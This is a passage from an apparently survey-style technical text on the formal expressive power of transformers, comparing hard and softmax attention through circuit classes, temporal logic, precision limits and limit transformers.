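| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 3 | b | 2 | b | 1 | a | 2 | c | 1 | a |
| Stored previous token | none | a | 3 | b | 2 | b | 1 | a | 2 | c | 1 |
| Logit for the query at 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | masked |

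Positions 2 and 8 both follow an "a", so they tie. The rightmost rule selects position 8 and outputs 2, which is correct. The leftmost rule would output 3, and average-hard attention would blend the vectors for 3 and 2. The first layer depends on the tie rule even more, because all earlier positions tie there. Softmax with the same logits would average all the earlier tokens instead of copying the last one.

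### Averaging over ties gives a count

The averaging that spoils the induction head is what makes counting possible. To recognise MAJORITY, let every logit in a head be equal, and let the value be 1 at each 1 and −1 at each 0. The average-hard output is then

(number of 1s − number of 0s) / n

and the network accepts if this is positive. For 11010, the output is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Merrill and colleagues prove in their paper on saturated transformers that a single layer with one such head recognises MAJORITY.

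Attention returns a count divided by the length n. All the counts at one position have the same denominator, so the network can add and compare them without knowing n. *Transformers with softmax attention*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2024, uses such comparisons to define DYCK-1, the set of strings that have as many closing brackets as opening ones and no prefix with more closing than opening brackets. One layer compares the two counts in every prefix, and a second layer counts the prefixes that have too many closing brackets.

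The difficulty is that a majority of one vote moves the average by only 1/n. The construction in the lecture notes clips the average to a small positive or negative number, also of order 1/n. Counts are whole numbers, so the clipped average never falls between these two values, and layer normalisation then enlarges it to 1 or −1.

Softmax can also do this averaging, because tied logits get equal weights at every inverse temperature. Uniform averaging, along with MAJORITY, is the clearest example of what softmax does easily and unique-hard attention cannot do, even with more heads and layers.

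### Why unique-hard attention cannot count

The proof uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A language is in the class AC0 if circuits of constant depth can recognize it using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length n. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. For example, a circuit can test whether a string contains 11 with one AND gate for each neighbouring pair of bits and one OR gate that combines the AND gates' outputs. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that PARITY and MAJORITY are outside AC0.

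Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that every language a unique-hard transformer recognises is in AC0. They convert the transformer into a circuit as follows:

1. At the start, each position holds its symbol, its index and the input length. This takes about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant.
2. In each layer, each of the H heads copies the vector at one position. The new vector depends only on the old vector and the H copies, so it is enough to store these. The number of bits grows by a factor of H + 1 per layer, or (H + 1)ᴷ over K layers. Since H and K are fixed, the total stays proportional to log n.
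3. Only the order of the logits matters, so the proof replaces each logit with its rank among all possible values. The rank also fits into a number of bits proportional to log n.
4. A function of c·log₂ n bits has a truth table with nᶜ rows. A circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can therefore compute every logit and every output.
5. To find the winner, the circuit compares all pairs of logits in parallel and keeps the leftmost position that no other position beats.

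Each transformer layer adds a constant number of levels to the circuit, so the circuit's depth does not depend on n. The proof allows any position embeddings and any functions for computing logits and outputs. It also covers the impossibility results for PARITY and DYCK-1 that Hahn had proved by fixing input symbols.

The second step shows where the limitation comes from. With four heads and three layers, the final vector holds copies of at most 125 input symbols, however long the input is. However well these symbols are chosen, flipping any other symbol would also change the answer to PARITY. This step fails with averaging, because the mean over an arbitrary subset of positions can take exponentially many values.

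Hao and colleagues use a reduction for DYCK-1. They start with a string of n brackets in any order, then add n opening brackets before it and n closing brackets after it. The longer string is correctly matched exactly when the original has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A constant-depth circuit for DYCK-1 could therefore test whether two counts are equal, which is also impossible in AC0.

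Unique-hard attention can still solve some tasks that need long-range comparison. Hao and colleagues show that a transformer with two layers of one head each can recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. In the first layer, each position uses position information to attend to its mirror image and marks any mismatch. In the second, the last position attends to the leftmost mark, if there is one.

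Evidence from training supports the unique-hard idealisation on PARITY but contradicts it on MAJORITY. Yang, Chiang and Angluin point out that softmax transformers can be constructed to recognise PARITY but that trained transformers fail to learn it, so unique-hard attention is the more realistic model in that respect. Merrill and colleagues, however, trained one-layer transformers for MAJORITY on strings averaging about 50 symbols, and found that the models generalised to strings several times longer. Models without position embeddings generalised best, and those with sinusoidal embeddings generalised worst.

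### Without position embeddings: the star-free languages

AC0 is only an upper bound. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that unique-hard transformers with strict masking and no position embeddings recognise exactly the star-free languages.

A regular language is one that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise. The star-free languages are the regular languages built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation for unlimited repetition. The language (ab)*, which repeats ab any number of times, is star-free despite its notation, because it consists of exactly the strings of a's and b's that do not start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The language (aa)*, strings of a's of even length, is regular but not star-free.

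The proof uses linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string. Its main operator for looking back is "since". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ holds at some earlier position and φ holds at every position in between. For example, "the current symbol is #, and b since #" is true at the end of a#bb#. Earlier work in logic had shown that LTL defines exactly the star-free languages.

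One attention instruction can compute "φ since ψ", which is true when ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between. Each position attends to the rightmost earlier position where φ fails or ψ holds, and returns whether ψ holds there. If it does, φ has held at every position in between, so "φ since ψ" is true. It is false if ψ fails there, because φ must then fail there too and ψ has not held since. It is also false if no such position exists.

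For the other direction, Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that the vectors in such a transformer come from a finite set. The alphabet gives finitely many starting vectors, and a unique-hard head can only copy one of them, so each layer produces finitely many. Logical formulas can then describe every vector. A head that selects the rightmost earlier position satisfying S and checks whether V holds there is written as "(not S) since (S and V)".

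Changing the assumptions changes the class:

- If each position may also attend to itself, as in standard language models, the transformer cannot distinguish a symbol from an immediate repetition of it. It then recognises (a⁺b⁺)*, where each letter may repeat, but not (ab)*.
- Sinusoidal position embeddings with rational frequencies add languages such as (aa)*. The class becomes exactly the regular languages in AC0, which still excludes PARITY.
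- With causal masking and rightmost ties, every added layer increases the power. A network with k + 1 layers can check whether a string over a, b and c contains k + 1 a's in a row once the c's are deleted, and no network with k layers can.

### Average-hard attention and threshold circuits

Average-hard attention can compute functions outside AC0 because it can count. The corresponding circuit class is TC0, which adds threshold gates to AC0. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can compute MAJORITY. TC0 also contains PARITY.

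Merrill and colleagues proved that average-hard transformers stay within TC0 if their numbers are floating-point. They define a float as a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, and require that the network's internal functions lengthen a number by at most a constant factor. The sum of n such numbers, each about log n bits long, still has about log n bits, and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute it. The rest of the proof resembles that of Hao and colleagues.

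The restriction to floats is essential. Merrill and colleagues show that with arbitrary fractions, one head can pack a whole string into a single number. Give each position i that holds a 1 the value 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th prime, and give every other position 0. For the string 101, the sum is 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The denominator, 10, is the product of the first and third primes, so its factors give the positions of the 1s. An unrestricted function applied to this number can then decide any language, including uncomputable ones. They consider this construction unrealistic and treat it as a reason to restrict the numbers.

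PARITY takes more than one uniform head, because the network must turn a count into an odd-or-even answer. With suitable position embeddings, a second head can look up the position whose index equals the count and read a mark there that shows whether the position is odd or even. In their work on simulating hard attention, Yang and colleagues describe such lookups and include PARITY among the tasks that average-hard attention solves through numerical relations.

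### Chain of thought removes the depth limit

The circuit results apply to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. In chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens and reads them back as input, so it can compute for any number of sequential steps. Pérez and colleagues simulate a Turing machine this way, which shows that average-hard transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete.

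The construction combines counting with selection. Each generated token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and whether it moved left or right. Averaging the moves gives the machine's current tape position divided by the number of steps. The transformer then uses this position for the tape lookup described earlier. The proof assumes exact rational arithmetic, position embeddings and no limit on the number of steps.

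If the number of generated tokens can grow only polynomially with the input length, these transformers recognize exactly the languages that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time. Yang, Chiang and Angluin credit this equivalence to later work by Pérez and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal.

### Tie-breaking changes the class

Yang, Chiang and Angluin's star-free theorem allows both leftmost and rightmost heads, but under a causal mask rightmost heads alone are enough. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that leftmost heads alone are strictly weaker.

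Rightmost heads can simulate a leftmost head in two steps. To find the leftmost position that satisfies S, the first step marks every position that comes after one satisfying S. The second step selects the only unmarked position that satisfies S. Leftmost heads can't simulate rightmost heads, even to read the previous token, which is the first step of the induction head. A leftmost head would need position i − 1 to be the only match before i, for every i. But once a position matches, it also matches for every later i, so the head would keep selecting it instead of the newer positions.

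Jerad and colleagues show that transformers with causal masking, leftmost hard attention and no position embeddings correspond to LTL with a single temporal operator, "past", which is true if a formula held at some earlier position. This logic can express that a string contains a and, anywhere later, b, and it can identify the first symbol as the one with nothing before it. It cannot express that b comes immediately after a. If the network gives its answer at an end marker after the string, the logic cannot check the last symbol either. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) compares "past" with a "yesterday" operator, which looks only at the previous position, and proves that neither can replace the other, because "yesterday" can check the last symbol but not the first.

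The restricted class contains the languages of automata that never return to a state once they have left it. Such an automaton cannot track the most recent write to a memory, because the stored value may switch back and forth. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this explains why transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, in which a model must recall the symbol after the latest "write" instruction. They also suggest that position schemes favouring recent tokens, such as ALiBi, may succeed partly because they approximate rightmost tie-breaking.

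### Fixed precision gives softmax the same limits

The leftmost class matters for softmax because some softmax transformers recognise the same languages. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with strict causal masking, no position embeddings and a fixed number of bits per number, whatever the input length, recognise exactly the languages that LTL with "past" defines. Average-hard transformers with the same precision recognise the same languages, and so do leftmost unique-hard ones, by the result of Jerad and colleagues.

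With fixed precision, attention cannot count over long inputs. If a head spreads its attention evenly over enough tokens, each weight falls below the smallest number the format can represent and becomes zero. At most N weights can be nonzero, for some fixed N. This makes even the "past" operator hard to compute, because a head that looks for earlier positions satisfying ψ returns nothing when too many positions satisfy it.

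Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The first layer looks for earlier positions where ψ holds, and is correct as long as there are at most N of them. The network then marks the positions where ψ holds and the first layer found an earlier ψ. There are at most N such marks, so a second layer can look for them without its weights vanishing. The answer is true if either layer finds something. Here is the calculation for N = 1:

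| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ holds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer finds an earlier ψ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark: ψ holds and first layer succeeded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer finds an earlier mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer succeeded (correct answer) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which kind of hard attention is more powerful therefore depends on precision. With unlimited precision, average-hard transformers can do everything that unique-hard ones can and also count. Jerad and colleagues point out that with fixed precision and no position embeddings, rightmost unique-hard transformers are stronger than average-hard ones, because selecting a single token does not require small weights.

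| Attention | Main assumptions | Languages recognised | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard | Any position embeddings and internal functions | Only languages in AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| Rightmost unique-hard | Strict causal mask, no position embeddings | Exactly the star-free languages | Yang, Chiang and Angluin |
| Leftmost unique-hard | Strict causal mask, no position embeddings | Exactly LTL with "past" only | Jerad and colleagues |
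| Softmax or average-hard | As above, with fixed precision | Exactly LTL with "past" only | Li and Cotterell |
| Average-hard | Floats, limited internal functions | Only languages in TC0, including MAJORITY | Merrill and colleagues |
| Average-hard with chain of thought | Exact fractions, unlimited steps | Every language a Turing machine can recognise | Pérez and colleagues |

To test their characterisation, Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluated them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, with five random seeds and three learning rates. The best run for each language reached 100% accuracy on all five languages inside the predicted class but made errors on every language outside it. The best accuracy was 52.1% on PARITY, 64.8% on checking the last symbol, and 87.7% on brackets without nesting. An LSTM's best run reached 100% on every language.

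The match is close, but vanishing weights cannot explain these failures. The experiments used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell note that a head could still attend evenly to every earlier token at these lengths. Some failures may be due more to which solutions gradient descent finds, or to how small the differences between averages become, than to what the numbers can represent. The successful training on MAJORITY also shows that a language outside the fixed-precision class can be learnable over a useful range of lengths. If attention computes its averages exactly and everything else keeps fixed precision, transformers can count again. This is the setting of C-RASP, a counting language that reappears in work on longer inputs.

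These theorems also treat the transformer as a classifier that gives one answer at the end of a string, while a language model makes a prediction at every position. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) compares the two uses. When each prediction only allows or forbids each possible next token, rightmost unique-hard transformers have the same power in both roles. Leftmost unique-hard transformers and fixed-precision softmax transformers are strictly stronger as generators. For instance, they cannot recognise the language (ab)* as classifiers, but they can generate exactly its strings, because each step only has to check the previous token.

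## When does a result about hard attention hold for softmax?

Under hard attention, a single token can decide the output of a transformer however long the input is. Softmax with fixed parameters does not allow this. Hahn proved, in the same paper as his impossibility results for hard attention, that changing one input symbol moves the output of a softmax transformer by at most a constant divided by the input length n. Yang and colleagues list four assumptions behind this lemma:

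- The transformer uses ordinary softmax.
- The number of parameters and their values do not depend on n.
- The operations at each position, such as feed-forward layers, are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that they magnify the difference between two inputs by at most a fixed factor.
- The position embeddings stay within a fixed bound.

A softmax transformer that imitates hard attention at every length must therefore either break one of these assumptions or have a margin between "yes" and "no" that shrinks as inputs get longer.

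### Why one symbol has so little influence

Suppose the symbol at position i changes, and the network gives its answer at some other position. Hahn follows the change through the layers:

1. Before the first layer, only the vector at position i is different.
2. The assumptions keep every attention logit between two constants, −A and A. By the dispersion bound, no attention weight can then exceed about e^(2A)/n, so the changed vector moves each head's output by an amount of order 1/n.
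3. In later layers the other vectors have moved as well, but only by order 1/n, and a weighted average of such small changes is no larger.
4. The feed-forward network multiplies the change by at most a constant. The number of layers is fixed, so the product of these constants is fixed too.

Hahn's proof treats the attention weights as fixed when the vectors change, although the weights change too. But one changed logit alters only one of n comparable terms in the softmax denominator, so this effect is also of order 1/n and the lemma still holds.

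The constant e^(2A) in front of 1/n can be enormous. If the logits lie between −10 and 10, it is about 485 million, so the bound is vacuous at ordinary input lengths. Hahn notes that his results are asymptotic and that, for any maximum length, some transformer handles every shorter input perfectly.

The lemma limits a softmax transformer's confidence but not its accuracy. Hahn considers a model that predicts the next symbol of a random bit string, where the string can end only after an even number of 1s. Two strings that differ in one bit need different predictions, but the model's outputs for them differ by only O(1/n). As n grows, the model's cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error that penalises low confidence in the right answer) approaches that of a model that uses only the frequency of each symbol. Hahn could not prove a similar limit on accuracy. He explains that proving softmax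 transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

### A correct answer with a vanishing margin

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) shows that a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax can achieve perfect accuracy on PARITY. The input consists of a classification token at position 0 followed by the bits, and n is its total length, including that token. Each position i receives i/n and a sign that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Let k be the number of 1s in the string.

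1. In the first layer, a head with equal logits averages over all positions. This gives every position the fractions k/n and 1/n.
2. The feed-forward network at position i compares i/n with k/n. It writes a mark of size 1/n if i = k, and 0 otherwise, so exactly one position carries a mark.
3. In the second layer, the classification token has two heads. One gives odd positions a logit of c and even positions −c, and the other does the reverse. Both average the marks, and the network subtracts the second average from the first.

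The result is positive if the marked position is odd, which means that k is odd. When n is even, it equals

(−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²

The margin has one factor of 1/n from the size of the mark and another from the attention weight on it. For the string 11010, n is 6 and k is 3. With c = 1, the margin is 0.042 and the network assigns "odd" a probability of 0.51. At n = 1,000, the margin is about 0.0000015 and the probability of the right answer is 0.5000004.

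Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it classified strings of lengths up to 1,000 perfectly. But its cross-entropy rose towards one bit, the value for random guessing, as the strings got longer. They could not train a transformer to classify the strings perfectly. When they varied the single parameter that computes k/n around its correct value, the loss oscillated so fast that gradient descent would have difficulty finding the solution.

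This network also shows that impossibility results for unique-hard attention do not always hold for softmax, since it recognises PARITY and no unique-hard transformer can. Limits on softmax transformers therefore need their own proofs. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that fixed-depth transformers whose numbers have about log n bits on inputs of length n recognise only languages in TC0.

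Constructions are harder to carry over to softmax when margins shrink. Yang and colleagues point out that if one part of a network produces answers separated by only 1/n, a later part that requires a clear 0 or 1 cannot use them. A proof that builds a large program from small hard-attention steps needs a fixed margin at every step.

### Changing the temperature or the position embeddings

One way to keep a fixed margin is to let the inverse temperature grow with n. Chiang and Cholak illustrate this with a language they call FIRST, the set of strings that begin with a 1. Suppose a head gives the first symbol a logit of c and every other position 0, and that attention weight on 1s counts toward acceptance while weight on other tokens counts against it. The first symbol is certain to determine the result only if c exceeds ln(n − 1), the gap at which one token gets half the weight. A model trained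 on short strings may learn a c that is large enough for them but too small for longer ones.

Chiang and Cholak's experiments fit this explanation. Transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. When they multiplied the logits by log n, models trained at lengths 10, 30, 100 and 300 all reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the same change raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4 for models trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

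A logarithmic factor is realistic, since some deployed language models already use one, but breaking ties takes more. Suppose a head must select the rightmost token that meets a condition, and sⱼ is 1 where token j meets it and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues replace these logits with

2γn · (sⱼ + j/(2n)) = 2γn·sⱼ + γj

Among matching tokens, each step to the right now adds γ to the logit. A token that does not match always has a lower logit than one that does, because a match adds 2γn and position adds at most γn. A token d steps from the one with the highest logit is therefore at least γd below it, and the length-independent bound from earlier applies. With γ = 3, the error in a true-or-false value is below 1/4, so a small feed-forward network can restore it to exactly 0 or 1.

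No error then reaches the next layer, so adding layers does not increase the error. Yang and colleagues use this to simulate every formula of linear temporal logic, and therefore to recognise every language that masked unique-hard transformers without position embeddings recognise. This requires an inverse temperature of order n, or of order i² at position i if the model generates text and the final length is not known in advance.

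Large position embeddings can do the same job at an ordinary temperature. If they include the number n, the query matrix can multiply each query by n, which has the same effect on the logits as multiplying β by n. Yang and colleagues give both options for each type of operation:

| Operation under hard attention | Size of position embeddings if β grows as n | Size of position embeddings if β = 1 |
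|---|---|---|
| Read the previous or next token | constant | n |
| Find the most recent match | constant | n |
| Count, and test the count | n² | n³ |

Embeddings of this size are further from practice than log-length scaling. The original transformer's sine and cosine embeddings never exceed 1, and layer normalisation would shrink large vectors. Yang and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their model because it might interact with these methods in complicated ways.

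They also argue that a fixed margin should require a factor of at least n, since Hahn's lemma implies a margin of at most 1/n without it. But the factor needed depends on the task. For FIRST, a factor of log n is enough, because the exponential in softmax turns it into a factor of n.

### Layer normalisation and rounding

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε). The original definition had no ε, and without it the operation is not Lipschitz-continuous. Chiang and Cholak exploit this by adding a layer that stores the margin s as the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). Normalisation turns the first entry into ±√(d/2), where d is the number of entries, however small s is. The PARITY network's output then has the same confidence at every input length.

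Every implementation of layer normalisation that Chiang and Cholak knew of adds a positive ε to avoid dividing by zero. With ε = 0.00001, the value they used in training, layer normalisation can magnify a small difference by a factor of at most about 316. The total factor over a fixed number of such layers also has a fixed bound, so the lemma applies again. In their tests, the constructed networks had lower cross-entropy with a positive ε than without normalisation, but the cross-entropy still approached one bit as the strings grew. They conclude that cross-entropy is probably not a very useful measure of what transformers can express, because it can depend on such small details.

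Rounding can remove errors, but the lemma still applies to some kinds of rounding. The small network that restores values to 0 or 1 magnifies differences by at most a factor of 2, so it can remove errors when the margin is already fixed, but it cannot turn a margin of 1/n into a fixed one.

Rounding to more bits requires a larger network. A feed-forward network with ℓ layers of width m computes a function with at most (2m)^ℓ straight pieces, and rounding to p bits takes at least one piece for each of the 2^p possible results. Yang and colleagues conclude that (2m)^ℓ must be at least 2^p. Telling a million positions apart takes about 20 bits, which requires a width of about 524,000 with one layer or 512 with two. They apply this bound to a construction by Sanford and colleagues, who round to about log n bits for inputs of length n. If the depth is constant, the width must grow as a power of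 n, so the same network cannot work for every input length.

### A general simulation theorem

Rounding to 0 or 1 works only when a network's intermediate values come from a small known set. Average-hard attention can produce arbitrary fractions, and errors in them propagate through the layers. Replacing hardmax with softmax and lowering the temperature still reproduces the hard network in the limit, because every part of the softmax network is continuous. Yang and colleagues suspect that many researchers rely on this argument, which gives no rate of convergence, and their main theorem provides one.

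Take any average-hard transformer. Let γ(n) be the smallest logit gap in any of its attention rows over all inputs of length n, which is positive because there are only finitely many such inputs. Let x_max(n) be the largest absolute value of any entry in the input vectors, or 1 if that is larger. Now keep all the parameters and replace hardmax with softmax at temperature τ(n). For any error target that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, there is a temperature with

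1/τ(n) = O( (1/γ(n)) · log(n · x_max(n) / γ(n)) )

at which every output vector is within the target of the hard network's output, on every input of length n. The factor 1/γ compensates for a small gap. The logarithm covers the number of competitors, the size of the vectors and the errors that earlier layers pass on. If the outputs stand for symbols whose vectors are a fixed distance apart, a small enough target makes the two networks give identical answers.

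The proof starts with one layer. If its input vectors carry an error of at most η, the error in its output is at most

K · x_max · ( n·e^(−γ/τ) + (x_max/τ)·η )

for some constant K. The first term is the weight that softmax leaves on the losing tokens, as in the single-row bound. The second is the effect of the inherited error. A logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so an error of η in the vectors can shift it by an amount proportional to x_max·η. Dividing by the temperature magnifies that shift before softmax turns it into wrong weights, and the wrong weights then multiply values whose size is itself proportional to x_max.

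Over L layers, the errors form a geometric series. Write a = K·x_max·n·e^(−γ/τ) for the new error in each layer and r = K·x_max²/τ for the factor by which a layer magnifies old error. The final error is at most

a · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(L−1)) ≤ L·a·r^(L−1)

which grows exponentially with depth at a fixed temperature. Set K, x_max and γ to 1, which is far more favourable than a real network, and let n be 1,000. With β = 20, the bound is about two millionths after one layer. Each of the next five layers multiplies it by at least 24, and after six layers it is about 40, so it guarantees nothing.

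Raising β increases r, but e^(−βγ) eventually falls faster than β^(L−1) rises. In the same example, these values of β keep the bound at 0.1:

| Number of layers | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | 9.2 | 28 | 56 | 123 |

Yang and colleagues say that the constant in their theorem hides an exponential dependence on depth. The error bound grows exponentially with depth, and so does K, which has to allow for activations that get larger with each layer. But the proof takes the logarithm of the error bound to find the temperature, so its final formula for 1/τ grows only polynomially with the number of layers.

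For a gap of 1/nᵏ, the theorem gives an inverse temperature of order nᵏ log n. Strobl and colleagues designed S-RASP, a language for programs that turn one string into another, and showed how to compile its programs into average-hard transformers with a gap of order 1/n³. Softmax transformers can therefore run all these programs with an inverse temperature of order n³ log n. At n = 1,000, that is about 7 billion, before any constant factor.

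A construction designed for softmax can work with a much smaller inverse temperature. For a task that chains a fixed number of induction-head lookups, Sanford and colleagues use a gap of order 1/n², for which the theorem gives an inverse temperature of order n² log n. The tie-breaking method needs only order n.

The theorem is most realistic when the gap is constant and the vectors are bounded, since the inverse temperature then grows only as log n. A head that matches tokens from a fixed vocabulary can have a constant gap, but a head that finds a token by its position cannot if the vectors also have a fixed dimension, because the scores of the n positions get closer together as n grows.

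### Exact selection by floating-point underflow

Hahn's lemma and the simulation theorem both assume exact real numbers, but computers round. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is 2^(−149), and a result below half of that underflows, meaning it rounds to zero. So e^(−x) underflows once x exceeds 150 ln 2, or about 104.

Softmax software usually subtracts the highest logit in a row from every logit before it takes exponentials, so the highest logit's exponential becomes e⁰ = 1. If every other logit is more than 104 lower, the other exponentials underflow to exactly 0 and the denominator is exactly 1. The row then puts a weight of 1 on the position with the highest logit and 0 on all the others, at any input length. Underflow is a jump, so it breaks the continuity that Hahn's lemma relies on.

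*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) uses this to convert a whole hard-attention construction to softmax. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. The one in the paper simulates a Turing machine that stores its tapes in queues, and each head only has to read the symbol at one fixed distance back. The position encoding gives that position a logit of 256 and every other position 0, so the gap doesn't depend on the content or the length. The learned parameters and the number of bits stay fixed as the input grows, but the position encoding and the context window change with the size of the problem. The simulation also assumes that the input is already in the model's memory in the right arrangement.

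Exact selection is only guaranteed under these conditions:

- The row has a single highest logit, at least 256 above all the others.
- The software subtracts the highest logit first, and its exponential function returns exactly 1 at 0 and exactly 0 at −256 and below.
- It adds up the numerator and the denominator in 32-bit arithmetic, divides once, and then rounds once to a format that contains 0 and 1.
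- The number format can represent the winner's value exactly, as it can for vectors of 0s and 1s.

Some common features, such as a cap on the logits or a small constant in the denominator, would break the guarantee. If the software divides the logits by √d, the gap before division has to be 256√d. Zhou and Lu note that PyTorch, TensorFlow and FlashAttention all subtract the maximum, but they do not claim that any of these meets the other conditions. The result also does not cover averaging over ties. For example, three tied tokens should each receive weight 1/3, which has no exact binary representation.

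Zhou and Lu state that nothing follows for exact real arithmetic. In that setting, a token whose score is 256 below the maximum still has e^(−256), or about 7 × 10^(−112), times the weight of the top-scoring token, so enough such tokens would together outweigh it. This would take a row of more than 10^111 tokens. In a row of a million, the off-maximum mass would be below 10^(−105). Underflow therefore matters for a theorem about all lengths, but with a gap of 256 it makes no practical difference on any input a computer could hold.

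Underflow in 32-bit arithmetic requires a logit gap of 104, which is unrealistic. The widest spread in the Gemma measurements described earlier was about 33.

### Using depth and width to avoid small gaps

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) also simulates Turing machines with softmax and low precision, but it uses a network whose depth and width are both of order log n, where n is the context length.

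The extra width solves the crowding problem by making room to write each position in binary, with one vector entry per bit, so positions stay distinct without small fractions. All queries and keys contain only −1, 0 and 1, so their dot products are whole numbers, and unequal ones differ by at least 1. After the usual division by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, the gap is at least 1/√d. Since d is of order log n, this gap shrinks far more slowly than 1/n.

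Multiplying both the query and the key matrices by a factor λ multiplies the gap by λ². The single-row bound requires a gap of order log n, so λ² must be of order √d · log n, which is (log n)^1.5 when d is of order log n. Then λ is of order (log n)^0.75, which is only about 7 for a million tokens, ignoring constants.

To read a tape cell, the transformer must find the latest step that wrote to it. Earlier constructions did this in one layer, with attention scores whose gap shrinks as a power of n. Brösamle and Eckstein use the extra depth for a binary search instead, which takes about log n layers, each of which needs only the moderate gap. After each attention step, a small network moves any entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value, so errors do not build up across layers. This correction roughly doubles the number of layers.

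| | Yang and colleagues | Brösamle and Eckstein | Zhou and Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exact real numbers | Rounded, with slowly growing precision | Fixed 32-bit softmax |
| Logit gap before scaling | Often 1/nᵏ | At least 1/√d, with d of order log n | 256, set by the position encoding |
| What grows with the problem | Inverse temperature | Depth, width and, slowly, λ | Context window and position encoding |
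| Agreement with hardmax | Approximate | Approximate, then corrected | Exact |

In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, the number of significant digits stays constant as n grows. Only the number of exponent bits increases, in proportion to log log n for attention weights and more slowly for activations. By their calculation, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They argue that similar rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

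Brösamle and Eckstein also tested whether this theory predicts what transformers learn. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a search algorithm step by step. Six-layer models learned this well when they could summarise their progress and continue from the summary, which kept the context short. Without summaries, models of the same size did badly on long searches, even when their training included searches of up to 16,384 tokens. In earlier theory, precision must grow with the context, which suggests using more bits, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations had almost no effect. Adding two layers solved the problem, as the new construction suggests. This is a single task, and they caution that their theorems still overestimate what transformers can learn through training. For example, their construction recognises every regular language up to a chosen length,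 but transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

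## What is a limit transformer, and when does it reduce to hard attention?

A transformer with learned position embeddings stores one vector for each position up to a maximum, N. It has no vector for position N + 1, so no single model of this kind can perform a task at every input length. Even if it stored a vector for every position, some positions would have to share the same vector, because d entries of p bits allow only 2^(pd) different vectors. With p fixed, a transformer needs a larger d to distinguish more positions, and changing d makes it a different transformer.

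Theorists have to study a sequence of transformers, one for each context length, and ask whether they all implement the same algorithm. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced the limit transformer to represent the whole sequence. Theorists use it to prove things about ordinary transformers, and nobody trains or runs one.

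### The definition

Huang and colleagues start from causal softmax transformers, but multiply the attention logits by log n, leave out layer normalisation, allow step functions in the feed-forward layers, and round logits and exponentials to p bits after the binary point. They then rewrite the transformer in terms of products of its parameters. For example, the purely positional part of a first-layer logit is a product of two position embeddings with the query and key matrices between them. This product is one number for each pair of positions, however wide the transformer is.

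A limit transformer stores these numbers directly, as a function φ. The logit of position i for position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ + φ(j, i)

and softmax is applied to sᵢⱼ · ln n. Three features set it apart from an ordinary transformer:

- Its context is unlimited.
- All its parameters and all values of φ have p bits, for some fixed p.
- Each head has its own φ, which can be any function of the two positions.

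The added term lets a fixed-width model do things that fixed-width position embeddings cannot. Suppose φ(j, i) is 2 when j = i − 1 and 0 otherwise, and the rest of the logit is 0. The previous token contributes exp(2 ln n) = n² to the softmax sum and every other token contributes 1, so the previous token's weight is above 1 − 1/n at every position and length.

An arbitrary φ would be too powerful, because it could contain a separate rule for every pair of positions. Huang and colleagues therefore impose two conditions:

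- PERIODIC: the position embeddings repeat after some number of positions, T.
- LOCAL: φ depends only on the distance between the two positions, and is 0 beyond some distance w.

With T = 2, for instance, the model can tell odd positions from even ones. It can also look back a fixed number of steps, but it cannot look up the 500th token by its position. All the positional information fits in a finite list of T embeddings and, for each head, w + 1 values of φ.

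### The length-generalization theorem

The theorem concerns an idealised learner, which chooses one transformer for each context length n:

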